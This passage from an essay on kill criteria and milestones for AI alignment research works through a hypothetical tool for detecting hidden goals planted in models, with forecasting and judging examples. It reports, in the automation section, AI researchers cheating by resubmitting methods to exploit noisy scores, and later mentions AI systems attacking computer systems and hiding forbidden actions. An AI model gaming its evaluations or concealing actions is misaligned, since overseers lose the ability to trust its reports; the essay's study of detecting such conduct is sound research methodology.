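The highest pass mark is the worst choice in both columns, although it looks the most rigorous. Half of the agendas that work would miss it, so missing it is weak evidence against an agenda. A team might choose 16 out of 20 as a milestone, because passing would raise the chance of success to 56 per cent. It could then use a much lower score as its kill criterion.

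Some agendas should stop even though preventing an AI catastrophe is worth so much. If the stakes are higher than the team thought, the team's next most useful safety project is probably worth more too. If the value of success and the value of the researchers' time on that other project both double, the break-even stays at 12 per cent. It falls only if this agenda has become more valuable compared with the alternatives.

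### Testing earlier

Waiting 12 months is expensive, so the team might prefer a test after six. A young tool has had less time to improve, and even if the agenda works it might pass only 60 per cent of the time. If useless tools still pass 30 per cent of the time, a fail leaves

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 12.5 per cent.

With success worth 50 and the cost of finishing still 6, this is just above break-even, so the early fail can't justify stopping.

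A slight change in any estimate would reverse the conclusion. But failing the early test is a good reason not to hire anyone yet, because committing to finish at that point has an expected value of only 0.25. If the two tests are independent, waiting for the 12-month result before committing is worth about 2.8, minus the cost of the extra six months. The team should therefore keep the project small and take the later test.

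A deadline should fall after an agenda that works would probably have produced the result, but before most of the money is spent. If no date meets both conditions, the agenda is a poor candidate for a kill criterion, and a time box may suit it better.

### Tests that share a flaw

The 2 per cent figure after two failures depends on the tests being independent. Suppose colleagues used the same training method to plant the goals in both sets of test models, and that method leaves no trace the tool can detect. A tool that would have worked on real hidden goals will then fail both times for the same reason.

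The size of the problem depends on how likely a working tool is to fail the second test once it has failed the first. If the tests are independent, that chance is 20 per cent. If the shared training method raises it to 65 per cent, the chance of success after two fails is 6.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and a team with a 6 per cent break-even should go on. If the chance of a second fail reaches 70 per cent, a working tool is as likely as a useless one to fail again, so the second test provides no new information.

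*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tried four interpretability techniques on models with deliberately planted behaviours and found that the models' interpretability depends strongly on the training method. Two sets of test models trained the same way might therefore provide little more evidence than one, so the second set should come from a different group using a different method.

Passes can also share a flaw. Two independent passes would raise the chance of success from 20 to 64 per cent, but they would raise it much less if both depended on the same leaked clue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a higher-stakes example, in which ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten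 assume the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, the real risk is much higher, even though no one made a mistake within any single paper. Such links are easy to spot when, for example, two papers use the same technique, but harder when a group of results depend on one another even though no two of them seem connected.

Google DeepMind's team faced this problem when it weighed several disappointing results for sparse autoencoders together. A team can list the possible excuses for failing each planned test. If two tests share an excuse, the second needs a new design.

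### Which mistake is worse?

In the example, a false stop is about seven times as bad as a false continuation. Worley (2019) argues for the opposite priority in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. Worley expects advanced AI to lead either to enormous benefits or to existential catastrophe, with little in between. Ignoring a research programme that would have succeeded delays the benefits, while pursuing one that unexpectedly fails could end in catastrophe. Worley concludes that, all else equal, alignment researchers should rather ignore a good programme than pursue a bad one.

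The argument conflates the decision to pursue a research programme that may fail with the decision to believe that an alignment scheme will work. Believing in a broken scheme can be catastrophic, because somebody may deploy a dangerous system on the strength of it. Working on a scheme and then discovering that it is broken wastes some researchers' time.

Suppose a developer is considering relying on the hidden-goals tool to clear a powerful model for release. The developer gains 50 by relying on the tool if it works and loses 950 if it doesn't, so it should rely on the tool only if the chance that it works is above 95 per cent. After one pass, the chance is 40 per cent. That is more than three times the chance the team needs to keep working on the tool, but less than half the chance the developer needs to rely on it. It would take five independent passes in a row to reach 95 per cent.

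Nanda separated the two decisions in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but had come to doubt that either interpretability or tests of outward behaviour would reliably catch a deceptive superintelligence. The essay still recommends investing in interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. (A commenter who works on controlling untrusted AI systems agreed about the unreliability and thought that the field was still overinvesting in interpretability. A low chance of perfect reliability doesn't settle how much of the field's effort a method deserves.)

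Worley's preference makes more sense if pursuing an agenda tends to lead to relying on it. An agenda that has run for years has supporters, users and a reputation, and a developer under pressure may treat it as good enough. Suppose that each time a hopeless agenda continues, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will rely on it and lose 950. That adds 9.5 to the expected cost of each false continuation, more than the cost of the remaining research. The break-even rises from 12 to about 26 per cent, and the team should no longer commit to finishing the tool without a test first. If a lab can reduce that 1 per cent chance, for instance by having a separate group decide what the lab may rely on, it can justify funding more long shots.

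Worley also allows the chance of success to override the preference for avoiding false positives. Worley finds that alignment schemes carry less risk of a false positive if they assume advanced AI won't be conscious. The paper still recommends assuming it will be, arguing that schemes which address only an AI's algorithms and behaviour are very unlikely to succeed.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that long shots are worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, simulated what would have happened if the labs had not explored, and found that their output and citations would have fallen substantially. However, the simulated labs were choosing among uncertain projects, and a lab can explore new projects while still abandoning old ones that fail. The study therefore gives more support for funding an agenda with a 20 per cent chance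 of success than for keeping one whose chance has dropped to 2 per cent.

### What to do first

A team can learn before the main deadline that it will fail. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends working first on whatever is most likely to fail per unit of time. This differs a little from Duke's advice to test the hardest part first, since people often call a task hard because it is long. A quick experiment that nobody has tried should come before a long calculation that the team has done many times.

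To compare tasks, Steinhardt treats failure as something that could appear at any moment while the team works. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without one is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to p, the task's chance of success, gives

λ = −ln(p) / t,

and the team does the tasks in order from the highest rate to the lowest.

Suppose three things have to go right for the hidden-goals tool to pass its test:

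| Task | Months | Chance of success | Failure rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a trace of hidden goals that doesn't depend on how the model acquired them | 2 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Turn the trace into a description that investigators can use | 6 | 85% | 0.03 |
| Make the tool run on the largest test model | 4 | 95% | 0.01 |

The chances multiply to about 40 per cent, matching the overall chance of a pass in the example. The team could start at the bottom of the table, using a trace it already knows about as a stand-in. If each failure shows up only at the end of a task, the team would then spend 11.3 months on average before it failed or finished. Starting at the top would take 6.7 months on average, and half the time the team would know the outcome after two.

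The exact order matters less when the rates are close, because nobody knows the probabilities precisely enough for a small difference to be meaningful. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If failures show up only at the end of a task, the team should do the easy one first, which saves an expected 24 minutes, compared with 18 for starting with the hard one. The formula above, which lets a failure appear at any time, slightly favours starting with the hard task.

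Steinhardt also recommends gathering information about a task before trying to complete it. Before spending six months on descriptions, for example, the team could write a few by hand for models whose goals it already knows, and see whether investigators can use them. If they can't, a better way of reading the trace won't help.

Steinhardt made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, then finished about one project every four months, though other changes also contributed. Steinhardt also warns against giving up too easily. A failed experiment usually rules out one version of an idea, and a researcher who feels that the approach is hopeless should look for an argument that it can't work. If the hidden-goals team finds no trace in two months, it should stop early only if it can explain why other ways of looking would also fail.

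### Short timelines

An agenda is worth less if its results may arrive too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in November all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

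The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

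Suppose the hidden-goals tool will be useful only if it is ready before such systems arrive, and the team gives this a 50 per cent chance. A working tool is then worth 25 on average instead of 50, and the break-even chance of success doubles to 24 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the team should no longer commit to finishing without a test. The result of the six-month test now determines whether the team should continue, because a fail lowers the chance of success to 12.5 per cent, far below break-even, and a pass raises it to 33 per cent. Shorter timelines therefore favour earlier deadlines, even though early tests are less accurate and the team has to accept more false stops.

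Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that late work may still have value. The first AIs able to do research could take over an unfinished agenda, and the further humans have developed it, the better they can direct the AI and judge what it produces. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own view of what to study. If a handover would make the team's unfinished tool worth 20 even in the late case, the average value rises to 35 and the break-even falls to 17 per cent, again below the team's starting estimate.

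In a reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and stressed what the same people could do for existing systems. In the example, a tenfold reduction would make success worth 5, less than the remaining cost of 6, so the team should stop even if certain to succeed. Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, accepted the idea of a handover but thought it changes what to work on now. The agenda must be credible enough that whoever directs the AI researchers will choose to pursue it, and engineering-heavy work should wait until engineering is cheap. The hidden-goals team could follow this advice by postponing the polished tool and concentrating on evidence that the traces exist. A suitable milestone would be for another group to run the test and extend the work using only the written notes.

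A team also shouldn't plan only for the shortest timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how probable each scenario is and how much difference one could make in it. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* applies this to the extreme case. A researcher who is convinced that nothing can reduce the near-term risk should work on longer-term projects, however likely an early catastrophe is.

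### Cheap experiments

Automation changes how much evidence a team can collect before a deadline. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a stronger model with a weaker one as its teacher. They were scored on how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap after seven days of refining existing methods. The AI researchers closed 97 per cent after five further days, for about $18,000.

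In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each attempt involved about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and each run lasted up to 48 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human participant. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the automated researchers beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours, although the humans had no chance to refine their ideas.

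If the hidden-goals team can try variants this quickly, its six-month test might become as informative as the 12-month one. Suppose automation raises a working tool's chance of passing at six months from 60 to 80 per cent, while a useless tool's chance stays at 30 per cent. A fail then lowers the probability that the tool works to 6.7 per cent, which is low enough to justify stopping in the original example, so the team can bring its deadline forward by half a year.

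But when attempts are easy to make, lucky passes also become more common. If the team tries five useless variants, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass 83 per cent of the time. A pass by the best of five would raise the chance of success only from 20 to about 23 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result on each problem came from roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Some of the AI researchers deliberately exploited the noise. The study confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. To guard against lucky passes, the hidden-goals team should choose its best variant on one set of models and score it once on another set that neither the researchers nor their AI agents have seen. Chen and colleagues did much the same with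 a benchmark hidden from the AI researchers, whose leading methods still beat the untrained models on all ten problems.

A large number of failures can mislead as well. When the AI researchers worked on excessive agreement with users, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share training data and an underlying network. If 150 variants of the hidden-goals tool fail, the team may have tried one idea 150 times, which is much weaker evidence than the failure of several different approaches.

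Some tests will remain slow. The most effective method from Anthropic's experiment produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, although this was an early trial of one idea. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Their list of open problems includes deciding when to stop an experiment early and finding quick measurements that predict the slow ones. Until researchers solve these problems, quick experiments can bring forward the deadline for finding traces of planted goals in small models, but not necessarily the deadline for showing that the tool works on a large system over a long task.

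The hidden-goals team can allow for this by setting separate dates for the two claims and limiting both the months and the number of scored attempts. It should also decide at the start what would bring a date forward, such as agents that can run the whole test overnight.

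## Wording the criteria and choosing who judges them

The hidden-goals team now has a test, a pass mark and a date. Its members could still argue over the result if they read the pass mark differently, or if only the people who built the tool can judge whether it passed. A set of 2024 predictions about sparse autoencoders shows how much a verdict can depend on a few words and on who interprets them.

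### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long argued that interpretability tools weren't useful enough in practice, published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The paper came out about two weeks later, and in *EIS XIII* (2024), written the same day, Casper judged that it had done three of the ten.

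| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Change the model's behaviour by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune the model through the autoencoder, beating existing methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
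| Show that the model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs without any examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
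| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the method | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Total | | | −0.74 |

Under Casper's rule, the paper scores 1 − p for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't do, where p is the probability he had assigned. The three successes add up to 0.26 and the seven misses to −1.00.

A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 20 per cent likely happen 20 per cent of the time. The expected score for each such prediction is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. At any probability p, the terms p(1 − p) and (1 − p)(−p) cancel, so a calibrated forecaster's expected total is zero however long the list is. The total also equals the number of events that happened, three, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74.

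The score therefore measures whether the paper did more or less than Casper expected, not how well he forecast. Every event he thought more likely than not happened, and none of the others did. But someone with no idea which events would happen would also have scored −0.74 by giving all ten a probability of 37.4 per cent. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes the two forecasts. Lower is better, and Casper gets 0.02 while the uniform forecast gets 0.22.

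Casper concluded that the paper had brilliant experiments but fell short of his expectations. The number is only weak support for that conclusion, because if his probabilities were right and the events were independent, there was a 33 per cent chance that none of the seven unlikely events would happen.

The sign of the total also depends on one judgement. Anthropic had identified features related to safety, and Casper counted this as demonstrating a useful type of task. He didn't count it as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic hadn't shown that its method could compete with other ways of doing the job. Casper had mentioned this requirement in May, but only in the explanation under the prediction. Somebody who read only the headings could honestly have counted a fourth success, which would have made the total +0.26. Casper was the forecaster, the judge and a critic of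 the work, and in the same post he wondered whether Anthropic's research was partly "safety washing", or work presented as safety research for the sake of appearances. His ruling seems reasonable, but a team whose funding depended on it would have had grounds for complaint.

### "The next paper" and other moving targets

In October 2024 Casper published a second list, this time of eight predictions about the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He put the chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data at 60 per cent. He gave each of the other seven, including finding new ways to attack a model and making arbitrary edits, between 10 and 20 per cent. The conditions now also required each result to be competitive with an appropriate existing method, which removes the ambiguity that determined whether his first score was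 positive or negative.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to a different part of the wording, the phrase "next SAE paper." He called this condition fragile because it depends on what a team regards as a publishable unit of work. If his colleagues achieved any one of the eight results, they would probably write a paper about it immediately instead of waiting for more. They might also publish a paper on the science of autoencoders or a negative result. Shah recommended asking how likely each result was by a specific date.

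Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 165 per cent, so he expected the next paper to achieve 1.65 of the eight on average, which didn't seem crazy to him. Another reader defended him, saying he obviously meant the next big paper, which wouldn't be a negative result. Within months Google DeepMind's team published negative results on detecting harmful intent, which became one of the best-known pieces of work on the method. The same reader agreed with Shah about dates. A prediction about the next paper depends on a minor detail, how researchers divide up their work, and ignores how long the work takes, which matters a great deal.

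The play-money forecasting site Manifold had already hosted a question based on Casper's first list, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. It would resolve YES if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so YES required five of the remaining seven. Shortly after the deadline, the question's creator wrote that he presumed this hadn't happened, left a short time for anyone to argue otherwise, and resolved the question as NO on 2 June.

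A presumption of failure is a good rule for a kill criterion too, because silence or delay then can't keep a project going. The threshold was less useful, because the answer would have been NO whether the field had achieved none of the seven or four of them, so the result reveals little about how much progress it made. The market's text also copied Casper's explanations along with his headings, with no indication of which parts were binding. In one explanation, Casper predicts that arbitrary edits wouldn't work well and then says he is confident that they would be competitive, presumably because a "not" is missing.

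Nanda posted another market, on whether anyone would use sparse autoencoders to beat the baselines on a practical task within a year. Casper admired its ground rules and thought its October 2024 price of 63 per cent was too low. As Casper describes it, one success by any group would resolve the market to yes, even if the method failed at almost everything else.

A question like this also needs a rule for results that don't hold up. After a two-week research sprint, Kantamneni and Engels announced in a title that autoencoder probes were good for "absolutely something". They changed the title after ordinary probes turned out to do as well. Anyone who had settled a bet based on the first version would have had to reverse the decision. A criterion can prevent such reversals by counting a result only if it holds up after an outsider has tried to improve the baseline.

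As AI systems do more of the research, a team should also specify in each criterion whether AI work counts. When asked about this, the creator of a prediction market on fully understanding a model by 2028 said that a solution found largely by AI assistants would count as a yes. One found by a hostile AI after it had taken over would not, because he cared about the market only as a guide to whether the research was worth doing now. A good way to settle such questions is to ask which answer would be more useful for the decision the criterion is meant to inform.

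### A ladder of milestones

Alongside his second list, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour. He meant them as a description of the field, but they also work as a series of milestones. For the hidden-goals tool, the series might look like this:

| Tier | What researchers do | Milestone for the hidden-goals tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pontification | Look at results and assert an interpretation | None, since anyone can claim that a pattern is a hidden goal |
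| Basic science | Use the interpretation to make a prediction, and check it | Strengthening the pattern makes the model pursue the goal more often |
| Streetlight or toy demonstration | Do a useful type of task under easy or hand-picked conditions | The tool finds goals that the team itself planted in a few small models |
| Useful engineering | Do a useful task better than other methods can | Investigators with the tool find more goals in unfamiliar models than investigators without it |
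| Net safety benefit | Reduce risk by more than the tool adds to it | A developer repairs a real model because of the tool, and the tool has not done more to make AI systems powerful |

"Streetlight" refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. When Casper wrote, he thought research had barely entered the fourth tier and had not reached the fifth. His best example was work by Schut and colleagues, who found new chess concepts inside the program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players.

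A team can use the ladder to decide which claim to test next. In its first months, the hidden-goals team should aim for the second tier, and a kill criterion that required the fourth would be premature. The 12-month test should require the fourth tier, because a tool that works only on models the team trained itself isn't worth another six researcher-years.

A result's ranking can also fall. Casper placed Marks's experiment on gender bias high in the third tier, but its ranking fell once deleting gendered words turned out to work well too. The fifth tier can't serve as a pass mark because it depends on what other people do with the tool. Casper had little confidence that AI companies would use such tools only for safety, and expected outsiders to find it hard to monitor how companies used them.

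### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is one of the most prominent dated goals in alignment research, but nearly every word of it needs a definition.

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Model problems" might mean only the dangerous ones, or everything that the "brain scan" Amodei describes as the long-run aspiration would look for: lying, power-seeking, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and gaps in a model's abilities. "Most" can't be measured without a full list of the problems in a real model, and nobody has one. "Reliably" could refer to how often a scan catches a problem that is there, how rarely it raises a false alarm, or both. "Detect"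 leaves open whether investigators may know what they are looking for, and "interpretability" leaves open whether they may also read what the model writes. The goal also doesn't specify a model, baseline or judge.

In the same essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. That range is his forecast, while 2027 is Anthropic's target, so missing the target would not show that the forecast was wrong. A team should distinguish targets from forecasts in its own documents, because missing a deadline that nobody expected to meet can't be a reason to stop.

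A version that somebody could settle might read:

> By 31 December 2027, an outside group will give Anthropic's auditors 100 versions of its best public model. Fifty will each have one serious problem, with five models for each of ten kinds of problem on a published list. The other 50 will have none. The auditors may read the models' internal activity but not their training data or written output. To succeed, they must correctly describe the problem in at least four of the five models for at least six of the ten kinds, and report a problem in no more than five of the models that have none. They must also correctly describe four of the five for at least two more kinds than a second group that can only chat with the models.

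Here "reliably" means four times out of five, and "most" means six kinds out of ten. If a method caught each problem half the time, independently, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on six kinds. The new wording is weaker than the original in one respect, because the outside group has to plant the problems, and it can only plant kinds that somebody has already thought of. But people who disagree about interpretability could still agree on whether Anthropic had met it.

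On the stricter reading of "by 2027", the deadline is the end of December 2026, and the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the goal. Its interpretability team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months, and much of the work Lindsey describes is forensic. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team helps establish what the model was "thinking" at the time. This is valuable, but explaining a problem after somebody has noticed it is different from detecting it, and the final wording of the goal should specify which one counts.

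AuditBench, which has 56 models, is the test closest to the version above. Tools that helped investigators with the easiest models, including interpretability tools, often made them do worse on models trained in other ways. A method with that record would be unlikely to reach four out of five on most kinds of problem. A deadline at the end of 2027 would still leave a year for better tools to appear, and progress has been fast.

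### Who should judge

Team members are the usual judges because they know the work best and cost nothing extra. Anthropic judged its own progress on a goal it set on 19 February 2026, which was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a target date of 1 January 2027, had moderate confidence of success, and planned to report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal had a measure, a baseline and a date, which most research goals lack. But "more substantial" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic had an interest in deciding that it had succeeded. Judging one's own work is tolerable for a milestone, where a generous ruling mostly flatters the team,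 but much riskier for a kill criterion, where it keeps people working on something that has failed.

A named outsider has less to gain from a favorable ruling than the researchers do. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* will be judged solely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades. He must decide whether anyone has found a pattern of thought inside a language model that AI and cognitive science didn't know about in 2006, which no formula could settle. Yudkowsky made his ruling more predictable by working through examples in advance. Finding that a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't count, and neither would a map of spatial coordinates or a well-known statistical algorithm.

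The price, which has stood at 26 per cent, still combines a forecast of what researchers will find with a forecast of what Yudkowsky will accept. Yudkowsky also explains that the question is meant to express the view that nobody will find such a pattern, so supporters of interpretability might want a different judge. A research team can avoid this problem by choosing a judge whom both its sceptics and its believers would accept, and by asking that person to rule on five or six imaginary results before the work starts. If the rulings surprise anybody, the criteria need rewording.

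Blinding protects against the judge's bias as well as the team's. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the investigators didn't know which goal they were looking for, and the person who marks the answers can be blinded too. A judge who doesn't know which guesses about hidden goals came from the new tool and which came from the baseline can do little to favor either. Blinding only works when the test produces separate answers that someone can shuffle, so it can't help with questions such as whether a theory has become clearer.

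Prediction markets, which people sometimes propose as judges, still need a judge themselves, because traders only forecast what that judge will decide. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of questions on the large betting site Polymarket end in a dispute, but thinks that the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus are a lot worse. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is a particularly bad example. The question is about a percentage, but the site displays a 36 per cent "chance", and the outcome depends on what "the research community widely agrees" on. Traders can't tell whether the 36 per cent means that researchers will understand about a third of the model or that they have about a one-in-three chance of understanding all of it.

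More precise wording can go wrong in subtler ways. Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* names three possible models, points to a published method, and includes a promise from its creator not to trade after an initial bet. It resolves yes if anyone ever gets a result statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. But the question doesn't say what that result should be evidence of, and a test for a difference between two methods can't show that they are equally good. "Anyone ever" also allows unlimited attempts. Only two people had traded on the question, which left the price at 50 per cent, while 789 had traded on Yudkowsky's much vaguer one.

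Precise rules can also produce unfair results. *Mantic Monday*, a column about forecasting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that traders have coined a rude word for people who were right about the world but lost their bets on a technicality. A research team could similarly fail a criterion if its tool finds a model's goal but describes it in words that the answer key doesn't cover. A judge with some discretion can prevent that, but might also accept special pleading. It is therefore best to limit the judge's discretion to questions listed in the criterion, such as whether two descriptions refer to the same goal.

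The best arrangement for the hidden-goals team gives several of these people different jobs. One outsider trains the test models and keeps the answers, and a second marks the guesses blind. The team explains its method but has no vote. A small market among colleagues is worth running during the year, because a fall in price from 40 to 10 per cent is an early warning. The market shouldn't decide anything, though, and it may not even give a good warning if some traders can influence the result.

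### Proving when you committed

None of this works if the team can change the criteria without anyone noticing. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong describes an easy way to prevent that. The author suspected that very small language models keep a piece of information in their internal activity only if they need it to predict the next token. To test this, the author saved numerical predictions for two kinds of data in a public code repository before training the models.

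The first prediction concerned models that learned paths through mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting point, so the author predicted that a probe for the starting point would do only slightly better on a trained model than on an untrained one. The limit was a gap of 0.10, and the measured gap was 0.15, which the author said left "no retroactive reinterpretation available". The author then weakened the hypothesis, adding that models also carry information forward from fixed places in the input, whether or not the task requires it.

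The second test used records of requests to a web server. The revised hypothesis correctly predicted that the model would keep the size of the first request. It also predicted that the model would not keep a running count of large responses, but that prediction was wrong by a wide margin, with a gap of 0.22 even after the author controlled for position in the sequence.

The models were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about large ones, but the dated record lets readers check the author's count of successful predictions, a use the author may not have intended. The author counts the idea about carrying information forward as having passed both of its advance tests. One of these appears to be the maze result, which the idea was invented to explain, so only one was a real advance test. Readers can work this out only because the dates are public.

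Git, the software that keeps such records, gives each saved version a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anybody changes the text, the fingerprint changes as well. The date is less secure, because it comes from the author's own computer and the author can set it to anything. The fingerprint shows what the text was, but somebody else has to hold a copy to show when it existed. Other methods have different weak points:

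| Method | What an outsider can check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document with an edit history | Who changed what, given access | The team can restrict access or delete it |
| Email to the judge | The text and the day it arrived | Nobody else sees it |
| Public web page | The current text, and older copies that others saved | The owner can edit it |
| Code commit on a public site | The exact text and the order of changes | The author sets the date |
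| Published fingerprint of a secret text | Whether a text revealed later is the original | An author can publish several and reveal the best |
| Public registry | The text and the date, held by a third party | Somebody still has to compare the result with it |

For most teams, emailing the criteria to the judge is enough. A public record is worth the extra trouble when outsiders will rely on the result, and it also shows how often a team changes its mind. Anthropic archives the former goals in its safety roadmap with the date it set each one, though the company controls the archive. To keep an answer key secret during a test, the colleague who trains the test models can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of goals at the start and reveal the list afterward, so that neither side can suspect the other of having changed it.

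### A criterion for the hidden-goals tool

The team can now write out the criteria in full. The 12-month date and the pass mark of 12 out of 20 come from the earlier calculation. The new conditions on false alarms and the baseline make a pass harder, so the team would have to estimate the pass rates again before signing. The required lead of four over the baseline is a compromise. If the tool and the baseline each find any given goal half the time, the tool will lead by at least four through luck about 13 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead would reduce that chance but also stop more agendas that work.

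> We signed this on 11 January 2027 and sent it to both outsiders the same day. We claim that our tool helps investigators find goals that a model is hiding, including goals that came from a training method we have never seen. To test this, a colleague at another organisation will train 20 models to pursue and conceal one goal each, using at least three methods, and will mix in 10 models with no hidden goal. An AI investigator will spend eight hours on each model with our tool, without access to training data, and then either describe a hidden goal in one sentence or report that there is none. As a baseline, the same investigator will spend the same time and money on each model using the best available tools that do not read internal activity, which the colleague will choose. To pass, the investigator must find at least 12 of the 20 goals with our tool and at least four more than with the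 baseline tools, and may report a goal in no more than two of the 10 ordinary models. We will hand over the final version of our tool on 10 January 2028, and we fail if we have not handed over a working tool by then. The result is due on 31 January. A second outsider will judge all the answers without knowing which tool produced them. She will mark an answer correct if it would let a developer predict what the model will do in a new situation where its goal matters. She has already ruled on six sample answers, which we attach. If the tool fails, all but one of us will move to other projects by 1 March 2028, and the last will have three months to publish the results and the code. This is binding unless there was a fault in the test itself, such as a model that never learned its goal. The judge alone decides whether there was a fault, and she may order one repeat, to finish by 15 March, in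 which case the moves wait for the second result.

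## Milestones for theoretical programmes

The hidden-goals team can settle its claim by counting the goals its tool finds, but theorists often have nothing to count. Someone working out what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, or whether any training method could guarantee it, may go years without an experiment that could prove them wrong. Theorists still produce results, though, and a team can name most kinds of result in advance.

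| Milestone | Example | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A theorem that an honest AI system can beat a dishonest one in a debate | Which assumptions the theorem may rest on |
| Counterexample | A situation in which a proposed training method produces a deceptive system | How far-fetched the situation may be, and whether it ends one proposal or the whole agenda |
| Definition | A precise account of what counts as explaining a neural network | Which cases it has to classify correctly |
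| Small case | An algorithm that explains a network with a few hundred parameters | Why success there would matter for a large network |

Proofs are the easiest theoretical milestones to judge, because a computer can often check them. But a programme usually has to produce definitions first, and those are the hardest to judge. For example, researchers can't prove a theorem about explanations until they have defined "explanation".

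### MIRI's verdict on its own project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of alignment, began new research directions in 2017. It hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that train neural networks) that people could understand and aim at a chosen goal. In 2020 it announced that the project had largely failed.

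Before the verdict, MIRI had published a general aim but no test for it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Outsiders can sometimes check whether this has happened. MIRI's example is logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A few years before developing it, MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. For the new directions, however, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that people would have to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also wrote that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, and those feats would have made good milestones.

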